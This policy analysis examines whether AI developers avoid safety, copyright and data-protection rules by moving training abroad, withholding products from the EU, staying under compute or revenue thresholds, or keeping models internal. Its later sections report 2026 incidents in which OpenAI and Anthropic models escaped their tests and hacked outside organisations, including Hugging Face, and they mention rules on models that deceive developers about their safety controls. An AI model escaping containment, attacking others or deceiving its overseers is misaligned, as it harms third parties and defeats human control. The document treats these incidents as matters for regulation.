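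Electricity and capital explain the project better than lighter safety rules do. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank as the most competitive countries in the Carnegie Endowment model, which gives most weight to how quickly a site can get electricity. The Emirati state also had money to invest, and its fund MGX was among the first backers of OpenAI's American data-centre programme. The partners announced the Abu Dhabi site before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and three months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Those duties would apply wherever OpenAI trained. OpenAI has also kept building in the United States, where its site in Abilene, Texas, is among the five largest in the world.

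Developers may still want lighter rules of other kinds. Planning and environmental permits contribute to data centre delays, so a government that can approve a site quickly offers both faster construction and lighter regulation. But those rules cover buildings and power plants, and a developer that avoids them still has the same duties for the model it trains there.

The American government attached conditions. Under the agreement of May 2025, the Emirati government promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to align its national security rules more closely with American ones to stop chips being diverted. Exports of advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed an American licence since 2023, a change that ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discusses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up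 to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

A developer that moves training from Texas to Abu Dhabi gives the American government more control over its chips, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi need an export licence and chips used in Texas do not. The developer also takes on political risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, after the war in Iran, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the wider expansion.

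### Copyright and the place of training

Training a model usually involves copying the works in its training data. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law generally governs copying done within its borders. A developer can therefore change which law applies by copying the works in another country.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, filed in Britain in 2023, a photo agency alleged that a London-based developer had copied millions of photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, so a commercial developer training in Britain would normally need a licence. But during the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

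Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. It argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. If the High Court had agreed, training abroad would have offered little protection to developers that supplied their models in Britain. In November 2025 the judge accepted that the rule could cover intangible objects such as models, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, and later received permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

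A week later, a Munich court took a different view in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies within the model. If higher courts adopt that reasoning, a developer could be liable for distributing or running a model in Germany even if it trained the model elsewhere.

Stability AI trained on American cloud computers, as many developers do, so the legal benefit may have been a side effect of where the computers were. Its case does not show that it trained abroad to avoid British law, and Getty has also sued it in the United States.

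Some countries explicitly allow the copying. Since 2019, Japan has let people and companies use works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 law lets companies copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot remove that right. But permissive copyright law has not been enough to attract the largest training sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* described Japan's role in AI supercomputing as marginal in 2025, six years after its copyright exception took effect.

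The European Union tried to remove the advantage of training elsewhere. Its 2019 copyright directive allows commercial data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy that covers those opt-outs. According to an explanatory recital, this requirement applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower standards abroad.

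Several copyright scholars doubt that the recital can achieve this. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, and a policy of complying with EU copyright law may not restrict copying that the law does not cover. The Commission can still ask a provider to explain its policy and can fine it for lacking an adequate one. But a photographer whose pictures a company copied in Texas would find it harder to sue over that copying in Paris.

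Copyright is a plausible reason to choose a training site because the potential cost is large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims over pirated books, although the judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A developer can also move the copying abroad by renting computers there, without moving its staff or headquarters.

### What a move would gain

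Among current laws, those aimed at the safety of frontier models rarely depend on the place of training.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Effect of training abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | None while the model is on sale there |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Little for a developer that still operates in California |
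| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None while the service is on offer there |
| British copyright law | Copying in Britain | Avoids the main claim about training |
| American chip controls | The chip, its destination and its user's headquarters | May add a licence requirement |
| Planning and pollution rules | Building and running the data centre | Replaces one country's rules with another's |

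New York's frontier AI law comes closer to regulating by location. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Any one of these was enough, so a developer that trained its models elsewhere would still have been covered if it served New Yorkers.

Moving a training run, like moving headquarters, would save a developer almost nothing on most safety duties, but it would be expensive. A one-year delay to a single 100-megawatt site costs as much as 500 maximum penalties under SB 53, according to the Carnegie estimate.

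Developers would have more reason to move training abroad if a government required a permit before training or limited how large a model a company could train. Such a rule would be hardest to enforce against a training run in another country, especially if the developer used the model only internally. Each large site that American developers build abroad would then make the rule easier to avoid, because a company with spare capacity in Abu Dhabi could move a run there without waiting two years for a new building. The United States could try to prevent this through the conditions on its chip licences, but other governments that wanted to restrict training would not have that control.

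## Would AI developers withhold products from a strict market?

A developer can avoid the AI Act only by keeping its model off the European market, because the Act still applies if the developer moves its offices or trains the model abroad. The largest American developers have stayed in Europe, but they have launched some products late, left out features or denied European companies a licence. Where the cause is known, it has usually been data protection or competition law, and there is little sign so far that the AI Act was responsible.

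### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, a provider takes on the duties for general-purpose models when it places a model on the EU market, meaning it first makes the model available there, whether or not users pay. A San Francisco company does this when it opens its app to customers in Paris. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open source and poses no systemic risk.

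A second test covers companies outside the EU whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. If a Texas firm ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid and sends back only the ranking, the Act can apply even though the firm never supplied its software in Spain. This test covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, but not models on their own, so a developer does not take on the duties for general-purpose models merely because someone in Europe reads text its model generated. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, which matters for models that a developer never sells.

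Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download their files. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer's terms clearly exclude the EU market, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe counts as the model's provider. A developer can therefore use a licence to pass its duties on to a customer.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. *Article 93*, as published by the Commission, also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

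The fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover apply to intentional or negligent breaches, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

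### What a developer would lose by leaving

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has annual sales of $50 billion and a fifth of that, $10 billion, is at stake in the EU. It makes a 30% profit on its European sales, or $3 billion, and complying with the Act costs it $200 million a year. The maximum fine is 3% of its total sales, or $1.5 billion.

| Choice | Yearly profit from the EU |
|---|---|
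| Leave the EU | $0 |
| Stay and comply | $2.8bn |
| Stay, break the rules and pay no fine | $3.0bn |
| Stay, break the rules and pay the maximum fine every year | $1.5bn |

Leaving is the worst choice in the table. The company would do better by leaving than by complying only if compliance cost more than $3 billion a year, 15 times the assumed figure.

The company might stay and ignore the rules, which pays if the yearly chance of a maximum fine is below 0.2/1.5, or about 13%. But the Commission can also press for the model's withdrawal, which would put the whole $3 billion at risk.

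Some providers have been slow to comply. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin examined the training data summaries that the Act requires. Most providers named well-known sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without giving the version, so outsiders could not tell which pages a model was trained on.

Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it would be larger relative to European profit for a company with few European customers. If the EU supplied only 5% of the company's revenue, its European profit would be $750 million at the same margin, and the maximum fine would equal two years of that profit. The company would then have a real reason to leave if it doubted it could comply.

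In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU later adopted duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed.

OpenAI now has more to lose by withholding products from the EU. ChatGPT had over 180 million users there in September 2026, up from 11 million in 2024, 何 reports. The 2024 figure appears to cover only ChatGPT's search feature, so the true growth is probably smaller.

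### Which laws have delayed products?

A company can stay in Europe and still withhold a single product. Companies that do this most often blame the AI Act, data protection rules or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). The main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a legal basis for using personal data, including to train models. The DMA makes the largest platforms open some of their features to competitors.

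| Product | What happened in the EU | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta postponed it in June 2024 and launched a text-only version in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 | Meta's licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU | Mainly GDPR |
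| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in April 2025, about five months after its American launch | DMA |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | DMA |

Meta had planned to train its models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram, but in June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to wait. Meta then announced that it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, saying the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. It objected to how regulators applied the GDPR to training, and it still planned to release the models in Britain, which has very similar data protection law.

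Meta put this decision into the licence for Llama 3.2 that September and repeated it for Llama 4 in April 2025. A company based in Berlin could not build a product with the models, but people in Berlin could use one built by an American company. It is doubtful whether a licence with that exception clearly excludes the EU market, as the Commission's guidelines require. If it does not, Meta would remain the provider once such a product went on sale in Europe.

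The DMA is the most likely reason Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones. In October 2024, the company released these features, called Apple Intelligence, to Mac users in the EU who set their computers to American English, but withheld them from iPhones there. The GDPR and the AI Act applied to both devices, while the DMA's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's.

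However, the DMA may not have forced Apple to withhold the features. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's decision as an admission that they would restrict competition. Apple also opposed the DMA and later called for its repeal, so iPhone owners' disappointment was useful to its campaign. By contrast, American companies already cooperate when the EU enforces rules on moving data between services and making products work together, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

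The size of the fines helps explain why companies hold back single products from Europe even when leaving the market would make no sense. The maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 10% under the DMA for a first offence, which is $2 billion and $5 billion for the invented company with $50 billion in revenue. Suppose a new feature would earn it $60 million in Europe in the first year, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that an immediate launch would bring the maximum fine. The expected fine is $30 million under the AI Act, $40 million under the GDPR and $100 million under the DMA. The company would launch if only the AI Act or only the GDPR applied, but under the DMA it would wait until it had settled the legal question. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum, so a cautious company may be overestimating the risk.

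### How often do models reach Europe late?

The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. GovAI's researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

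The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, or about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined seem to combine the two markets. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially to training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused delays. Figueiredo (2026) reported this result under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The difference between the EU and Britain supports this reading, since the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks EU regulators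 enforced theirs more aggressively than British regulators did and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in Britain. One plausible reason is that Meta gave its Llama models away, so withholding them from Europe would have cost it little direct revenue.

Most of the time, Europeans could use the best model available. The one exception was Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Software developers in Europe could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, but Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, a delay that users in Britain did not face.

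Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI found none among models released to the public in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had made the rules clearer.

Whether regulation caused the delays is less certain than how many there were. Companies rarely publish their reasons, and those that do may blame a law when the product was not ready. The study also weights minor and major models equally. It covers only models from four American companies, so it leaves out Apple's delays and features that a company adds to an existing model.

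The study does not show how companies will respond to the AI Act either, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. If the Act starts to delay releases, the evidence will come from models launched after August 2026.

Some recent restrictions were unrelated to European law. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), Anthropic judged the cybersecurity risks of its Claude Mythos model too severe for a public release and instead shared it with selected organisations, which by June 2026 included the EU's cybersecurity agency. After a US order made Anthropic withdraw two models that month, GovAI suggested that US national security policy might now limit European access more than regulation does.

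### Meta and the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

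Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, although it too worried about slowing AI in Europe.

Refusing to sign the code did not release Meta from any duty in the Act. A company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it may ask companies that refuse for more information. It must also take account of commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. If signing reduced the invented company's yearly chance of a maximum fine by five percentage points, signing would be worth $75 million a year.

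Complying with the code probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic little extra, since both already published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous abilities. A developer of open-weight models has more to worry about, because it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore better evidence that it disliked the code than that it planned to leave Europe, where it kept offering its assistant.

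### The Brussels effect

A developer that stays in Europe can offer its European version everywhere or build a separate product for Europe. When companies follow EU rules worldwide because a single version is cheaper, the result is called the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012). It is the opposite of a race to the bottom, because the rules of the strictest large market become the standard.

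In an interview published as *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) listed five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, regulators able to enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move. Finally, companies must find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to make different versions of their product for different markets.

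The fourth condition separates AI from much of banking. Bradford argues that capital can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome but consumers stay where they are. A London office could take an American company's dollar deposit, but a developer that wants German customers has to serve them in Germany. In *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), she adds that companies can rarely afford to give up the EU market. European demand for American AI also seems hard to shift. 何 reports that France's national research centre tried to limit its staff's use of American AI tools but gave up because staff needed them too much.

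Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of the Brussels effect to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, using its share of world GDP as a floor. Figures for AI spending and software sales suggested 20–22%. They thought companies would stay in the EU market, and that some would sell EU-compliant products elsewhere.

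They expected the strongest effect on high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, which the Commission thought would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. The effect there would depend partly on whether compliance required "early forking", meaning a change so early in development that a company would have to maintain two separate models.

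The forecast that companies would stay has held up so far. The prediction about high-risk systems is untested because the EU postponed the duties for them. For general-purpose models, the record is mixed. A developer has little reason to train a separate model for Europe, and once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it can use the results everywhere. But developers can easily vary what they release in each country, as Meta did through a licence and Anthropic did by delaying a web app. They also had reasons other than EU law to test their models. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the Act existed, and California now requires large developers to have one.

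Siegmann and Anderljung made a less prominent guess that looks good in hindsight. They wrote that the DMA and a companion law on online content might change how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also doubted that companies would apply much of the DMA worldwide, since they could cheaply make a separate European version, as Apple has roughly done. They listed slower European launches as a possible downside of regulation.

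They also expected other governments to copy parts of the EU's law, and thought California was more likely to do so than the US Congress. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares the EU's focus on riskier uses. California's SB 53 resembles the AI Act in requiring safety documents and incident reports, but its compute threshold is ten times higher. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an imperfect consensus among governments, which still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover. These similarities do not prove that governments copied the EU, because lawmakers facing the same technology may reach similar answers independently.

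Siegmann and Anderljung did not foresee the pull of lighter American regulation. They thought a "Washington effect", in which strict American rules spread abroad, was unlikely. In *AI report card update!* (Lewis Silkin, 2026), the British law firm Lewis Silkin used the same phrase for that pull. It predicted that the effect would endure and cited Britain, where a year of promises had produced little binding AI law. A government can decide not to regulate even if no developer has withheld a product from it.

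## Can a developer stay where it is and fall outside the rules?

A developer can stay where it is and fall outside a safety rule if its model is too small for the rule or it never releases the model. Banks did something similar when they moved loans into separate companies to lower their capital requirements. There seems to be no documented case of a developer shrinking a model to escape a threshold. Unreleased models are the larger gap, because lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers them. The European Commission may soon have to take a position on this in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

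### Computation and revenue thresholds

Computation is a convenient basis for a rule because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until later. Models that use more computation also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" law for developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

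The AI Act uses computation as a proxy for capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations meets this test, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists factors it may consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach in the EU market.

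| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | No test | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heaviest duties |
| A model just below the computation threshold | The Commission can still designate it | It is not a frontier model |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature |

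California's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which the text in AGORA defines as companies under common control, so a large company cannot escape the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a company that has raised billions from investors and has very little revenue is not a large developer under SB 53 and needs no risk framework, however powerful its models are.

EU rules have a separate gap for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission considers such a company a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 9 × 10^24 without taking on a provider's duties. That is 90 times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The original developer keeps its duties if it put the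 model on the EU market, but it may know little about what the other company changed.

### Does computation still indicate ability?

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as American regulators certify aircraft, reported that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms had improved about as quickly. At that pace, a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train one year could be matched with 10^26 the next, and the new model would not exceed California's threshold. Growth in computation has the opposite effect, because a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations one year and four times as many the next would cross the threshold even if its new model posed little danger.

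Other techniques further weaken the link between training compute and ability. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on much of the larger model's ability with less training compute. It can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves the answers without adding to the training total. But according to PolicyRisk, California counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, so a developer cannot get below 10^26 by splitting its training into stages.

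No developer is known to have sized a model to stay under a threshold, but that is only weak evidence that none has. Developers rarely publish exact training figures, and a company may choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. But the largest developers would have to give up a lot of training compute to stay under a threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and would have had to cut that by almost three-quarters to get below the EU threshold. A developer whose model would end up near the threshold anyway has more reason to stop just below it.

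In California, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A developer with $300 million in revenue thus escaped most of the duties without changing its business. Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. According to the National Law Review, the state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

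### How firms behave near a precise limit

Banks have found it easier to adjust their size, because a bank with $9.9 billion in assets can do nearly the same business as one with $10.1 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act put banks above $10 billion under a new consumer regulator and led to caps on the fees they earn from debit-card payments. It originally applied stricter safety rules starting at $50 billion. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that banks approaching these thresholds slowed their growth and restructured their balance sheets. Some merged to spread the fixed costs of compliance over more assets. Financial technology companies also built products around banks below $10 billion, which could still charge the higher fees.

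ICLE cites an estimate that crossing the $10 billion threshold reduced a bank's annual profits by about 0.41%. Crossing the $50 billion threshold cost about 0.11% of profits, or $4.16 million a year in compliance, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. These sums are modest, but they exclude lost card fees, which may have mattered more. ICLE wants lawmakers to repeal or reform several of the thresholds and concentrates on the harm they do, so its paper is more useful for understanding how banks respond than for judging whether the rules were worthwhile.

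Vaguer rules might make it harder for firms to settle just inside the limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tested this idea by simulating markets of 80 firms each on a computer. The firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule required to breaking it openly. They learned by trial and error which ones made money, and they could copy profitable rivals. Customers weighed price, quality, reputation and risk. The simulation compared a vague limit on risky conduct with a precise, machine-readable one.

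Under the precise rule, 41.1% of firms ended up just inside the limit, compared with 36.7% under the vague rule. More firms also broke the precise rule, and harm to consumers was higher, at 0.202 compared with 0.175 on the model's own scale. When the regulator kept updating the precise rule, harm fell slightly, to 0.194, but firms stayed about as close to the limit.

In another design, the regulator made its audits less predictable and also stepped in when it saw signs of harm, instead of checking only whether firms had met the limit. Harm fell to 0.177 with the same expected number of audits, mostly because of the checks on harm, but this only returned it to about its level under the vague rule.

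These results come from a simulation with invented numbers and do not describe any real industry. The simulation assumes that conduct near the limit costs firms less and harms consumers more. It also assumes that a clearer rule helps firms adjust faster and copy each other more, so part of the result is assumed from the start. He claims only that such assumptions are enough to produce gaming, and does not argue against precise rules. For AI, the closest match to the simulated checks on harm is the Commission's power to designate an AI model below 10^25 operations, since that power depends on what the model can do. SB 53 has no equivalent.

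### Choosing a supervisor within the EU

A vague rule leaves more to the supervisor's judgement, so companies have more reason to care who supervises them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, required every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox by August 2026, in which companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that if one country's authorities interpret the Act more generously than another's, companies may look for the most lenient sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage".

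Companies would gain less from an AI sandbox than American banks did from changing charters, because a sandbox cannot relax the law and completing one creates no presumption that a product complies. Ahern also worries that too few companies will join, partly because they would have to share confidential information. She based her warning on member states' preparations up to June 2025, when there was not yet much behaviour to observe.

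The sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems. They don't let a frontier developer choose who supervises its general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for those models throughout the EU.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some internal models never reach the public. Staff may use them for office work or to design and train the next generation of models. Pistillo reports concerns that the latter use could speed up AI development beyond what people can control.

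An unreleased model can also harm outsiders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, at least for large developers. The AI Act does not mention internal use by name, but it applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use there. Pistillo argues that a developer does this when it gives staff in a European office an internal coding assistant. The Act might also apply if staff in San Francisco ran the system and colleagues in Europe used its output.

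General-purpose models are harder to bring within the Act because the duties for them start only when a developer places a model on the market. Pistillo relies on an explanatory recital in the Act, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually need software and tools around them to be useful, so most would count. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable models.

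The main counterargument comes from the same recital, which excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this basis, the law firm Weil answers "Generally, no" in *Are you a GPAI model provider* to the question of whether the Act covers internal use. The Commission accepts the exclusion but treats a model as on the market if its internal use fails either condition.

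Much therefore depends on what "essential" means. A model that writes much of ChatGPT's code, or trains its successor, might be essential to ChatGPT, while one that summarises staff meetings probably is not. Where the model is used could also matter, because Pistillo's main arguments depend on someone in the EU using the system or its output. It is unclear how courts would define that connection.

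### The research exemption

Even if internal use is generally covered, a developer could argue that it was doing research. The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because another recital distinguishes such research from research aimed at a product. He finds a similar distinction in EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers trained to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that a company used to improve the training of its next product would not.

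The analogy has weaknesses, some of which Pistillo points out himself. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but its work is clearly scientific. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include privately funded work and technological development. And a discovery about how models learn may contribute to science and then become part of a product within a month.

Pistillo thinks the exemption for earlier testing ends when a company starts using the system internally. But a company may use a model in one department while another is still testing it, and the Act does not specify which activities count as testing.

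The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. That term refers to temporary trials outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, so it does not fit well when a model accidentally escapes a test and attacks a real company.

### The planned EU investigations

These arguments now bear on two real incidents in 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

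Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

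Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer powerful models in the EU, and the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission might therefore not have to prove that an escaped model was itself on the market. It would still need to link the failure to a model that was on the market. That would be easier if the escaped model was an early version of a product than if the company never meant to sell it.

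An investigation might not settle the matter. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the companies promised better containment and the Commission accepted, it could close the cases without ruling on internal deployment. If it imposed a fine, the company could challenge the decision in court. If the Commission lost, developers could be free to test their most capable models outside the Act as long as they did not release them or use them for anything else.

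## How have AI regulators responded so far?

Between 2024 and December 2026, governments loosened some AI rules, tightened others and argued over which level of government should write them. The main loosening came before the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, pressure shifted towards stricter rules, some of which developers themselves requested.

| Date | Step | Direction | Likely driver |
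|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Looser than planned | Objections from developers, politicians and researchers |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Tighter than before, looser than SB 1047 | Advice from an expert group |
| December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Looser, and towards the federal level | Rivalry with China, wish for one uniform rule |
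| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI law | Looser | Probably lawsuits |
| June 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models | Slightly tighter, federal | Models' hacking abilities |
| July 2026 | EU postpones duties for high-risk systems | Looser | Late technical standards, worry about competitiveness |
| July 2026 | Two members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Tighter and federal, but only proposed | Catastrophic risk, wish for one uniform rule |
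| August–October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic ask California for stricter rules | Tighter, but only proposed | The Hugging Face attack |
| October–November 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission demands evidence from developers, and California sues OpenAI | Tighter enforcement of existing laws | The attack and similar incidents |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest workable rules for frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In its final report in June 2025, the group favoured a "trust, but verify" approach, and Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. Wiener's office stresses in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. The new bill also left out the yearly outside audits in SB 1047. A novel provision requires developers to report some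 cases in which a model deceives them about how well its safety controls work.

Although SB 53 was looser than a bill that never became law, it gave California's developers more duties than they had before it took effect on 1 January 2026. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

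New York and Illinois then went further than California. Their frontier AI laws, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with SB 53, give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, while California usually gives them 15 days. Their maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times California's. Illinois also requires outside audits. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, though New York and Illinois had less reason to fear that developers would threaten to leave, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

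### The EU's postponement

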